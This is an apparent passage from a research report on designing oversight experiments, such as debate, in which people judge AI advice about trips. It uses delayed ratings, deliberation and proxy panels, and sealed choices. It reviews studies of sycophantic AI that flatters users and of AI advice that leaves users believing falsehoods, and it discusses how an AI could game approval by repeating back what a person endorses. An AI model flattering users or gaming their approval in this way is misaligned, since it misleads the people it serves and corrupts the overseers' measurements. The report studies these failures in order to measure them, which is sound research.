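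Asking for the participant's judgment two weeks after they come home is a reasonable compromise for a weekend trip, but for a new job the team would need to wait months. The team should fix the interval in advance, like the rest of the target specification.

### BITE and its eight participants

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried out delayed ratings in everyday life using BITE, a browser extension built for the study. BITE detects when someone is talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, and asks them to rate the conversation on five-point scales. If an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a hotel booking, later appears in the person's Gmail, BITE shows the original conversation again and asks for new ratings.

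Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. Homework made up 69 percent of the captured conversations and travel 5.8 percent.

| Dimension | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
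| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

People mostly became less favourable. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned it had been repealed. But another raised his ratings for a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

Only the fall in trust reached the usual significance threshold of .05, and it is weak evidence. With five independent tests and no real changes, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one p-value falls below .05. A standard correction for five tests would require a value below .01. The small number of participants is a bigger problem, because one or two different people could have changed the result. The tests probably compared participants rather than conversations. The reported p-value of .068 for clarity is what the test's usual approximation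 gives when four people's averages change and all four fall. If each rating counted separately, 29 falls and no rises would give a p-value far below .001.

BITE also had no comparison group that rated the same conversations again without any related event. Some of the decline could come from high first ratings, which had more room to fall than to rise, or from the surveys, which one participant said had made her more critical of the AI's flattery. The study does show that the procedure is feasible, since people will install such a tool and reconsider some of their ratings after acting on an answer. It doesn't show how often or in which direction people in general change their minds.

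The experimenters also have to decide what to remind participants of at the follow-ups. Gebreegziabher's participants found it easier to reconsider a conversation when they could see what they had asked and which pages they had visited since. In an experiment on trips, showing the AI's arguments again would give it a second chance to persuade. The experimenters should show the two original one-line descriptions and leave out both the conversation and the participant's earlier answers. Participants will still remember some of what was left out, but they will all get the same reminder.

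### Larger trials of AI advice

Three much larger trials followed people who discussed personal matters with an AI: *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

| | Luettgau and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
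|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,302 | 992 | 1,364 |
| Conversations | One, of 20 minutes | Five, on consecutive days | Twelve, over three weeks |
| Groups compared | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | AI with a memory of earlier chats, with survey answers about the person, or with neither | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI |
| Last measurement | Two to three weeks later | After the fifth conversation | At the end of the three weeks |
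| Drop-out | About 5 percent | 9.75 percent | 15.7 percent in the AI groups |

In Luettgau's trial, about 76 percent of the people who got advice from an AI on health, careers or relationships later said they had followed it, compared with about 60 percent of those who chatted with it about hobbies and also got suggestions. Right after the conversation, the personal-advice group had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Measuring well-being only on the first day would have shown the harm but not that it was temporary.

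Akbulut's team at Google DeepMind studied relationship advice from AI. After the first session, people with either kind of personalised AI were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The gap then narrowed, most clearly in the group whose AI had the survey answers. By the end, the groups did not differ in how much they regretted their decisions or what they had shared. The early gap may not reflect the AI's knowledge of the person, since the AI with a memory had nothing stored in the first session, only instructions to personalise.

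A sycophantic AI affirms whatever the user thinks. After each session, Ibrahim's participants rated it as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral AI, felt better, and were more determined to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, though, those who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it would not have shown up in ratings of the AI alone.

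Immediate measures therefore erred in both directions, so experimenters can't correct them by assuming that people are always too generous at first. Immediate ratings can also be high when the advice changes nothing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations of real money did not differ.

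None of the three longitudinal trials fully tests the delayed-judgment design, because the researchers tracked well-being, attitudes and reported behaviour but did not ask participants to make the original decision again.

A delay also doesn't guarantee that people will notice a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's guidance in ways that didn't fit their values, which the researchers detected from signs such as expressed regret. But when users had come to believe something false, approval was still above average, and most of these users showed continued belief rather than regret.

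### People defend what they chose

Suppose the participant picks the mountains, goes there, and says two weeks later that she would pick them again. The mountains may have suited her, or she may be justifying her decision.

Psychologists usually study whether choosing changes preferences by asking people to rate some items, choose between two of them and rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall. For decades researchers took this as proof that choosing changes preferences, but in 2010 Chen and Risen showed that stable preferences could produce the same pattern. If the first rating is imprecise, the choice adds information about what the person liked all along, and the second rating will tend to agree with it. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes their control group, in which people rate everything twice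 before choosing, so the choice can't have caused any shift between the two ratings.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoid the problem, with 2,191 participants. Choosing still had a moderate effect on preferences, averaging 0.40 standard deviations.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no such effect with real money. They offered each person a lottery alongside another that was obviously better or obviously worse, so that chance determined whether she took or rejected the first one. When people later chose between that lottery and a new one, they picked it about as often whether they had taken it or rejected it before. But nobody had to give up anything attractive in the first choice, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic leave open what happens when a choice involves a trade-off.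 Choosing between the coast and the mountains involves a trade-off, so experimenters should expect some justification of the choice.

One remedy is to randomise which trip people get. The experimenters tell each participant in advance that she has a two-in-three chance of getting the trip she picks and will otherwise get the other one, so it still pays to choose honestly. They do this in both the oversight arm and the plain-chat arm, and later ask how satisfied everyone is. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

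| Average satisfaction (0 to 100) | Got the trip they picked | Got the other trip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight method | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| Plain chat | 75 | 65 | 10 |

Part of each difference could come from people defending their pick, or from disappointment at not getting it. If these affect both arms about equally, the extra 8 points are evidence that the oversight method helped people pick trips that suited them. But if a debate also makes people more attached to their picks, some of the 8 points may come from that. The drawback is that a third of the participants spend a weekend somewhere they didn't choose. Some will refuse to go, and the team needs more people to get a reliable average for the smaller group.

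### Luck changes the verdict

If it rains all weekend, the participant may call choosing the mountains a mistake, although the forecast was good and she chose sensibly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of other people's medical decisions and gambles, and their outcomes. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the same bias.

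Whether this is an error depends on what the team is trying to measure. The rain counts if the team wants to know which trip turned out better for her, but it is noise if the team wants to know whether the AI helped her choose well with the information available.

In the second case, the team can ask before the outcome is known, for example a week after the choice and a few days before departure. But she would then answer without having seen the mountains, and the main reason for waiting was to let her learn what they are like. The team can ask both before and after the trip, though she may repeat her first answer to be consistent. It can also spread departures over several weekends and check whether people who had rain give different answers. This separates the effect of bad weather from that of bad advice for the group, but not for any one person.

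### She never sees the other trip

A participant who went to the mountains instead of the coast knows what the mountains were like, but her idea of the coast still comes from a booking page and whatever the AI told her. If the AI undersold the coast, she has no reason to regret missing it. Asking her later doesn't help, because she learns nothing new about the coast in the meantime.

Letting people try both options, in random order, deals with this directly. This is much easier with two articles than with two weekends. A short trial can also favour whatever pleases people at once. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent, usually because they felt it understood them or was easy to talk to. These were not the people in the three-week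 trial, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds. But they could not have learned from three exchanges with each AI how weeks of use would affect their satisfaction with other people. Trying both options is therefore most reliable when the trial lasts about as long as the experience being judged.

### Tastes adapt

People's ratings can also change as they get used to what they have. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 people talk every weekday for four weeks to an assigned version of one AI model. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of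 the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings did not change this way, so a question about usefulness may be less sensitive to timing than one about enjoyment.

The team can treat the answers from two or three dates as separate target specifications and report them all, since neither the first-day answer nor the fourth-week answer is simply the correct one. Kirk and colleagues also recruited a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and came back a month later, which helps separate the effects of repeated experience from those of passing time. Adding dates or a separate group increases the expense, and every extra date gives people another chance to drop out.

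### Unhappy people leave

Participants who disliked their trip may not come back to say so. *Who's in Charge?* notes the same gap in its data, since a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the conversation. In the BITE study, 111 of the 182 conversations had no follow-up rating, perhaps often because no matching email arrived. The larger trials kept far more of their participants, and their researchers found no significant difference in drop-out between groups. This makes comparisons between the groups more reliable, but the people who left could still have been less satisfied than those who stayed. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only participants who completed all five sessions.

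Suppose 200 people take a trip and 160 answer the later question, of whom 120 say they would make the same choice again. That is 75 percent of those who answered. The figure for all 200 would be 60 percent if the 40 missing people would all have chosen differently, and 80 percent if they would all have chosen the same. The team should report this range alongside the 75 percent.

Researchers can narrow the range by following up with the people who left. They might pick 20 of the 40 at random and offer each $30, up to $600 in total, to answer a single question by text message. If all 20 reply and only 5 would make the same choice again, the best estimate for the whole group falls to 65 percent. Some uncertainty will remain, because some people will ignore the offer and researchers must not contact anyone who has withdrawn from the study. Holding back part of the fee until the last question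 is cheaper and keeps more people in from the start, but some may then click any answer to get paid.

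## Using a deliberation panel as the standard

A friend may notice blind spots that a participant still has after waiting two weeks. Experimenters can bring in other people by using a *deliberation panel*, a group that receives information about a decision, discusses it and gives a reference judgment. Panels can answer three questions, only two of which are about what a particular person wants.

| | Discussion group | Proxy panel | Public panel |
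|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trip do I want? | Which trip would she want? | Which trip should people choose? |
| Who answers | The participant, after talking with others | Other people, after learning about her | Other people, on everyone's behalf |
| Reference judgment | Her own private answer | The majority's prediction about her | One verdict for all participants |
| Concerns one person's preference | Yes | Yes | No |

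A public panel suits decisions that bind everybody, such as a city's budget. It is a poor standard for planning someone's weekend away, because it counts every participant with minority tastes as mistaken. A proxy panel can unintentionally turn into a public panel, because panellists who know little about the participant may judge by what most people like.

### Setting up the panels

| Step | Discussion group | Proxy panel | Public panel |
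|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Six people facing the same choice, three leaning each way | Five friends of the participant, or five strangers | A random sample of the public |
| Briefing | A file that gives each trip equal space | The same file, her questionnaire and a recorded interview about past holidays | The same file |
| Facilitation | A moderator gives both trips a hearing and keeps their own view hidden | The moderator also stops panellists from arguing about what they would choose themselves | As in the discussion group |
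| Final vote | Each person chooses alone and unseen | Each panellist privately predicts her choice under the target specification | Each panellist votes privately |
| Replication | New groups of similar participants | Five new people judge the same participant | A new random sample |

Proxy panellists should not see the participant's conversation with the AI or any of her earlier choices. In a discussion group, she may repeat the AI's arguments to the others, so the team should not mix people from different arms of the experiment. Otherwise, participants in the plain-chat arm could hear arguments that came from a debate.

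The cheapest discussion group consists entirely of participants. At $15 an hour, 90-minute sessions for 140 participants cost about $3,150, plus moderators. Grouping each participant with five people who have never spoken to the AI raises the cost to $18,900. The cheaper version has a statistical drawback: the six participants in each group have talked to each other, so their answers are not independent.

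### What deliberative polls have found

The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls are the most developed model for a discussion group. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three completed the weekend. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without a briefing or discussions.

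The briefing gave arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked it for balance. Participants discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and agreed on questions to put to panels of competing experts. Each person rated every proposal from 0 to 10 in a questionnaire before and after the weekend. The final questionnaire was confidential, and there was no show of hands.

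Some of the largest changes were:

| Proposal | Party | Support before (percent) | Support after (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65 | 34 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79 | 40 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23 | 62 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82 | 59 |
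| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62 | 21 |

The control group's views barely changed. On 19 of the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply, Republicans and Democrats ended significantly closer together or on the same side. Discussion seems to matter more than reading here. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A participant's answer after a discussion may therefore differ from her answer after two hours alone with the file.

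Whoever writes the briefing can strongly influence the result. Opinions on immigration became markedly more sympathetic, despite the organisers' efforts at balance. This could be due to better information, stories from participants with undocumented relatives or friends, or a slant in the briefing that none of the reviewers noticed. Comparison with the control group cannot separate these explanations, because that group received neither the briefing nor the discussion. For a choice between trips, the team can ask two people to write briefings independently, then randomly assign one briefing to each group. If 70 percent of participants choose the mountains after reading one briefing and 45 percent do after reading the other, the "considered preference" depends partly on who wrote the briefing.

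Most of the changes in policy views also faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Average score | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
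| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Deliberation appeared to have no lasting effect on policy views compared with the control group. The researchers reply that a public consultation needs people's judgment while the arguments are fresh, so later reversals do not undermine it. That defence works for a decision about a trip next week but is weaker for one about a new job, because the participant will live with her choice long after she has forgotten the discussion.

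### The pull of the group

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push groups toward extremes. If most members start on one side, they hear more arguments for that side, and they also adjust their views to match those of people around them. Deliberative polls try to prevent this with balanced briefings, trained moderators and confidential answers. (More than 90 percent of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.)

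The narrower gap between the parties does not show that these measures removed all group pressure. Most Democrats already opposed cutting refugee numbers, and their opposition grew from 58 to 75 percent over the weekend. They may have heard good arguments or moved toward the majority view in their group. A private vote protects someone who disagrees with her group, but it can't help if a one-sided conversation has already changed her mind. Experimenters can test for this by randomly varying how many members of each group lean toward the coast at the start. If participants' final choices vary with that number, their answers depend on which group they were assigned to.

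Studies of annotators, people paid to label data, show more closely what happens in small groups. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers for their main experiment. One task was to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic, which is partly a matter of opinion. The other had written rules and involved deciding whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a place. The researchers formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The members argued in a text chat under pseudonyms, then answered separately and could call the case "irresolvable".

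Discussion made people's answers on the rule-based task significantly more accurate. Smaller comparison groups, who only saw others' answers or looked at the case again, showed no detectable improvement. So the improvement seems to have come from exchanging reasons rather than from knowing that others disagreed.

Schaekermann and colleagues also tested whether dissenters gave in to the majority. Groups that started two against one were about as likely to end with everyone on the majority's side as not, and the researchers concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. This is weak evidence, because they counted groups that stayed divided together with groups that the dissenter won over. The test would give the same result if dissenters almost never won and the other half of the groups stayed divided. Workers could also earn a 50-cent bonus when their whole group agreed on the correct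 answer, which gave a dissenter some reason to give in.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) found even larger benefits from discussion in pairs. On the lived-in-a-place task, live discussion raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when they only read a written counterargument. On a word puzzle, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. The researchers had checked that each puzzle had one best answer, so when two people came to agree, they had usually found it. Agreement about a preference, such as where to spend a weekend, is harder to interpret because one person may just have given way.

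Chen and Zhang's (2023) annotation system collects more context for ambiguous cases and sends disputed ones to discussion. A proxy panel can do the same. If panellists are split because nobody knows whether the participant can drive, the team should ask her. If they all know she gets carsick but disagree about how much carsickness she would put up with for a good view, they can discuss it.

### Letting an AI mediate

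A moderated weekend in a hotel is expensive, and AI could make deliberation much cheaper. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and first published in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
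2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members rank the top drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces revised statements from the criticisms, and the members rank those and choose between the original and revised winners.

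The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the research involved 5,734 people in the UK, who rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent preferred the AI's statements. Groups were less divided afterwards. But after the round of criticism, the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

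The Habermas Machine produces a statement for a group, so it naturally suits a public panel. A statement that everyone can accept may reveal little about what any one member wants. Six people split between a trip to the coast and one to the mountains might all endorse "a restful weekend with fresh air and good food", and the experimenters would still not know where to send any of them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the members never talk to one another directly.

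Experimenters could still use such a mediator to pass arguments around a discussion group, then ignore the group statement and record each person's private choice. The mediator should be a different model from the one under test, because a model that has already recommended the mountains might favour them again when it summarises the discussion. Using an AI mediator may also make recruitment harder. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This suggests that an AI-mediated panel could attract people who are unusually trusting of AI, though the study did not test the quality of any AI's output.

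### How well others know what a person wants

The best evidence on proxy panels comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies of how accurately they predict what patients want. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, researchers asked patients whether they would want various treatments in imagined situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and asked relatives or other chosen representatives to predict the answers. Across 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios, the predictions were right 68 percent of the time.

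More recent results are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies relevant to dementia, lists results with a median agreement of 71 percent and an interquartile range of 64 to 75 percent.

The closest precedent for a proxy panel is an experiment by Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*. They recruited 64 Swiss families, 253 people in all, and randomly chose one member of each to play the patient. Each patient went to another room and answered 24 questions, such as whether to treat pneumonia with antibiotics if an accident had left the patient in a persistent vegetative state. The relatives predicted the answers separately, then discussed them until they reached a joint decision.

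| Who predicted the patient's wishes | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|
| A family member picked at random | 67 |
| The person the patient would have chosen | 68 |
| The relative the law would appoint | 70 |
| The family, after discussion | 71 |
| The family, by majority vote | 72 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, and the small differences between the methods were not reliable. Pooling opinions may have added little because relatives often make the same mistakes. Nearly all the methods leaned toward predicting that the patient would want treatment. Accuracy averaged 85 percent in scenarios where most patients wanted it, 70 percent where most did not, and only 60 percent where patients were divided. Oversight experiments use decisions that divide people, so their proxy panels may score closer to 60 percent than 70. Groups did have one advantage in the divided scenarios, where only family discussion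 and voting were clearly better than chance at telling which patients wanted treatment.

The experiment also shows why a proxy panel needs an odd number of members. The family votes tied in 17 percent of cases. Voting was right about 71 percent of the time when Frey and colleagues counted ties as decisions against treatment, and 64 percent when they counted them as decisions for it.

High accuracy can also mean that everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, relatives and other proxies predicted with 96 percent accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 97.5 percent of the patients said yes, and 97.5 percent of the proxies predicted yes. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, corrects for this:

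κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the proxies' answers had been shuffled, they would still have matched the patients' about 95.1 percent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than shuffling. The proxies knew what people in general wanted but showed little knowledge of the person they were answering for.

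Some of the mistakes proxies make come from their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partners' wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. The evidence is mixed on whether talking about the decision in advance helps. The dementia review includes a study in which proxies did better after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher, while *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which earlier conversations made no significant difference. The briefing should therefore include a recorded interview with the participant, but the team should test whether it improves predictions.

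These figures somewhat understate how well relatives know each other, because patients' own answers also change over time. Even so, a proxy panel is a crude standard. If it is right 70 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, an oversight method that is truly 15 points better than another will appear only 6 points better. When the participant can answer for herself, her judgment should usually be the main standard. A proxy panel's advantage is that the AI has never spoken to its members. If participants switch to the mountains after talking to the AI and the panels still predict the coast, the experimenters have reason to examine what the AI told the participants.

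### What a second panel can show

A panel's verdict may depend on who happened to be in the room. The team can check by having another panel, with different members, judge the same participants. Suppose a randomly chosen proxy panel has probability *p* of picking the mountains for a given participant. Two independent panels will then agree about her with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This gives 82 percent agreement if *p* is 0.9, 58 percent if it is 0.7, and 50 percent if it is 0.5. When agreement is close to 50 percent, there is no settled answer to what a panel would conclude about her, so the team cannot blame an oversight method for missing it. The team should report these cases rather than drop them, because they may be the hardest decisions in the study.

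The team should also compare the panels' agreement with a baseline, which is how often two panels judging different people would agree. If panels pick the mountains for 80 percent of participants, the baseline is 68 percent. Suppose two panels judge each of 100 participants and reach the same verdict on 72 of them. That is only 4 points above the baseline, so most of the agreement comes from the mountains being popular. The team can calculate the baseline from its own data by pairing each verdict with another panel's verdict on a different participant.

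A discussion group is harder to replicate because the participant remembers her first discussion when she joins another. The team can instead compare groups of similar people. In groups of six, chance can make the share choosing the mountains vary with a standard deviation of up to about 20 percentage points. If the shares vary much more than chance would produce, participants' answers depend on which group they joined. The team can practise this analysis on the labels and conversations published by Schaekermann and colleagues, who had as many as 16 separate groups discuss each of their most ambiguous cases.

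Strong agreement between panels still does not prove that they are right about the person. Suppose the participant's questionnaire says that she belonged to a hiking club for six years. Two proxy panels pick the mountains, and twenty more would probably do the same. But she joined the club to spend time with a boyfriend who loved hiking, and she has no wish to hike again. Replication catches mistakes that differ from panel to panel, but this one comes from the briefing they all read. Similarly, a second set of relatives would probably have shared the Swiss families' tendency to assume that patients want treatment.

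The team can make shared mistakes less likely by putting friends on one panel and strangers on the other, and by having different people write the two briefings. After the participant has given her own reference judgment, the team can also show her the panels' reasons and ask whether they got anything about her wrong. She could then explain about the boyfriend, and the team would learn that the panels agreed because of a misleading line in her questionnaire.

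## Using endorsements kept hidden from the oversight method

A panel can misjudge a participant because its members know her only through a briefing. Asking her directly avoids that, but if the AI can find out what she approves of, it can score well by repeating it back to her. Machine-learning researchers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them only for the final score, because a model that has already seen the test questions may have memorised the answers. Similarly, a *held-out endorsement* is an approval or choice by the participant that the team records but hides from the oversight method until scoring.

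The analogy to a test set is imperfect because a participant can change her mind while the oversight method is running, whereas the labels in a test set stay fixed while the model trains. It therefore matters whether she gives her endorsement before or after the method runs.

### Sealed choices and masked comparisons

With *sealed choices*, she decides before the method runs:

1. She reads a file on each of eight pairs of trips and chooses, under the conditions in the target specification.
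2. Someone outside the team stores her answers where neither the AI nor the people running it can see them.
3. The oversight method runs on different pairs. If the method is debate, she judges debates about those other trips.
4. The AI uses her verdicts to pick a trip for her in each of the eight sealed pairs. The team then opens her answers and counts the matches.

The main attraction of using sealed answers is that the oversight method can't have influenced choices the person made before it started. The AI has to make the final choices, because the person could match her own sealed answers just by remembering them. This also resembles how people would oversee a capable AI in practice, checking some of its decisions and hoping that it handles the rest similarly.

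In a *masked comparison*, the person judges after the oversight method has been used. The AI writes a one-page plan for her weekend, and she picks the plan she would take from a set containing that plan and several others, unlabelled and in random order. By then she has whatever information the method gave her, and she is comparing finished plans rather than one-line descriptions. But the method may also have pushed her toward its own plan, which needs a separate check.

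### Three studies that predict a person's choices

Three studies come close to the sealed design: *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025). In each, an AI questions a participant and then predicts choices it hasn't seen. The researchers hid these choices from the AI, but participants made them after the conversation, so the AI could have influenced them.

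| | Li and colleagues | Handa and colleagues | Blair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 388 | 39 to 48 per group | 21 and 9, in two studies |
| Subject | News articles, stealing bread, email addresses | News articles | Respectful behaviour, driverless-car dilemmas |
| Time with the AI | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 16 and 18 minutes on average |
| Test | Yes-or-no answers to new cases | 15 choices between two articles | Labels on 20 scenarios |

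Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask people what they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each new case. If it estimated 0.8 and the person said yes, it scored 0.8. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences instead. In most comparisons, GPT-4 predicted people's answers better after questioning them than from written descriptions, though not all the differences were statistically reliable. The descriptions could also contradict the choices people went on to make. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

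The researchers also checked whether the questioning had changed people's answers. On each test question, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a description. This is somewhat reassuring, but only 26 to 30 people wrote descriptions in each subject, too few to reveal a modest shift on any one question. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out in the overall share.

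Handa and colleagues added a statistical model to choose the questions. GPT-4 listed ten features that an article might have, such as whether it discusses science. The model estimated how much the person cared about each feature, picked the comparison expected to improve that estimate most, and updated the estimate after each reply. GPT-4 only put the comparisons into words. This combination learned people's preferences faster than GPT-4 alone. The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but the rankings poorly predicted which articles they chose.

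Blair and colleagues wanted people to work out their views while talking with an AI system. In one study, participants decided whether a character gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. The system, built on GPT-3.5, guessed what rule each person was using, suggested features they hadn't mentioned, and asked whether those mattered. Its later predictions scored 68 percent on an accuracy measure that weights both labels equally, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the driverless-car study, the figures were 65 and 53 percent, but a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79 percent.

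In interviews after the apple study, five of the 21 participants said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. They labelled the test scenarios after reconsidering, and the comparison version had no record of the dialogue that prompted the change. Part of the nine-point gain may therefore come from the system having a record of changes it had prompted. Collecting some labels before the dialogue and hiding them from the system would have shown how large that part was.

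### Why these are tests of elicitation

Elicitation, or finding out what someone wants, is only part of what an overseer needs from an AI. In these studies, the person already had nearly all the information relevant to the answer. The AI asked questions and made predictions, but it never recommended anything based on knowledge she lacked. She therefore had no chance to catch it in a mistake or a lie, and a dishonest AI would have had nothing to gain from lying.

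The test answers were also mostly quick judgments. Deciding from a headline whether to read an article takes a few seconds, and the reader may regret the choice soon after starting the article.

The sealed design needs three changes to become an oversight experiment. First, the participant makes her sealed choices after reading the full file, so that they reflect her considered preferences. Second, the AI has information about the practice trips that she lacks. Third, in some conversations the experimenters instruct the AI to argue for a trip they picked at random, so that she has advice to resist. If the AI's final picks still match her sealed choices, she has conveyed her preferences through her oversight despite the bad advice.

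### Defending a choice one didn't make

Masked comparisons, and every design that asks people to confirm what they want, assume that approval is evidence of preference. Research on *choice blindness* casts doubt on this. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They objected at the time in only 13 percent of cases, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down.

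Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the trick to the kind of labelling that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty online workers each selected the better reply from 20 pairs of AI replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, 200 times in all, the page showed the reply the worker had rejected. The reply carried no A or B label, and the other reply was no longer visible.

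People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 percent unreported. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons, then checked the results by hand:

| What the reason referred to | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9 percent) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The reply they had really chosen | 69 (34.5 percent) | Praise for details about Columbus that the displayed reply lacked |
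| The swapped-in reply | 42 (21 percent) | Praise for a list of steps that only the displayed reply contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5 percent) | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case, a worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a reply that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The worker praised that claim as specific and accurate.

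The 91 percent figure probably overstates how oblivious people were. People clearly defended the wrong reply in only the 42 reasons in the third row. The 69 in the second row suggest that people remembered their real choice and either missed the swap or kept quiet about it. Nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped photographs on 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything, a sign that people can register a swap without reporting it. People also noticed more swaps when the two pictures differed more in quality.

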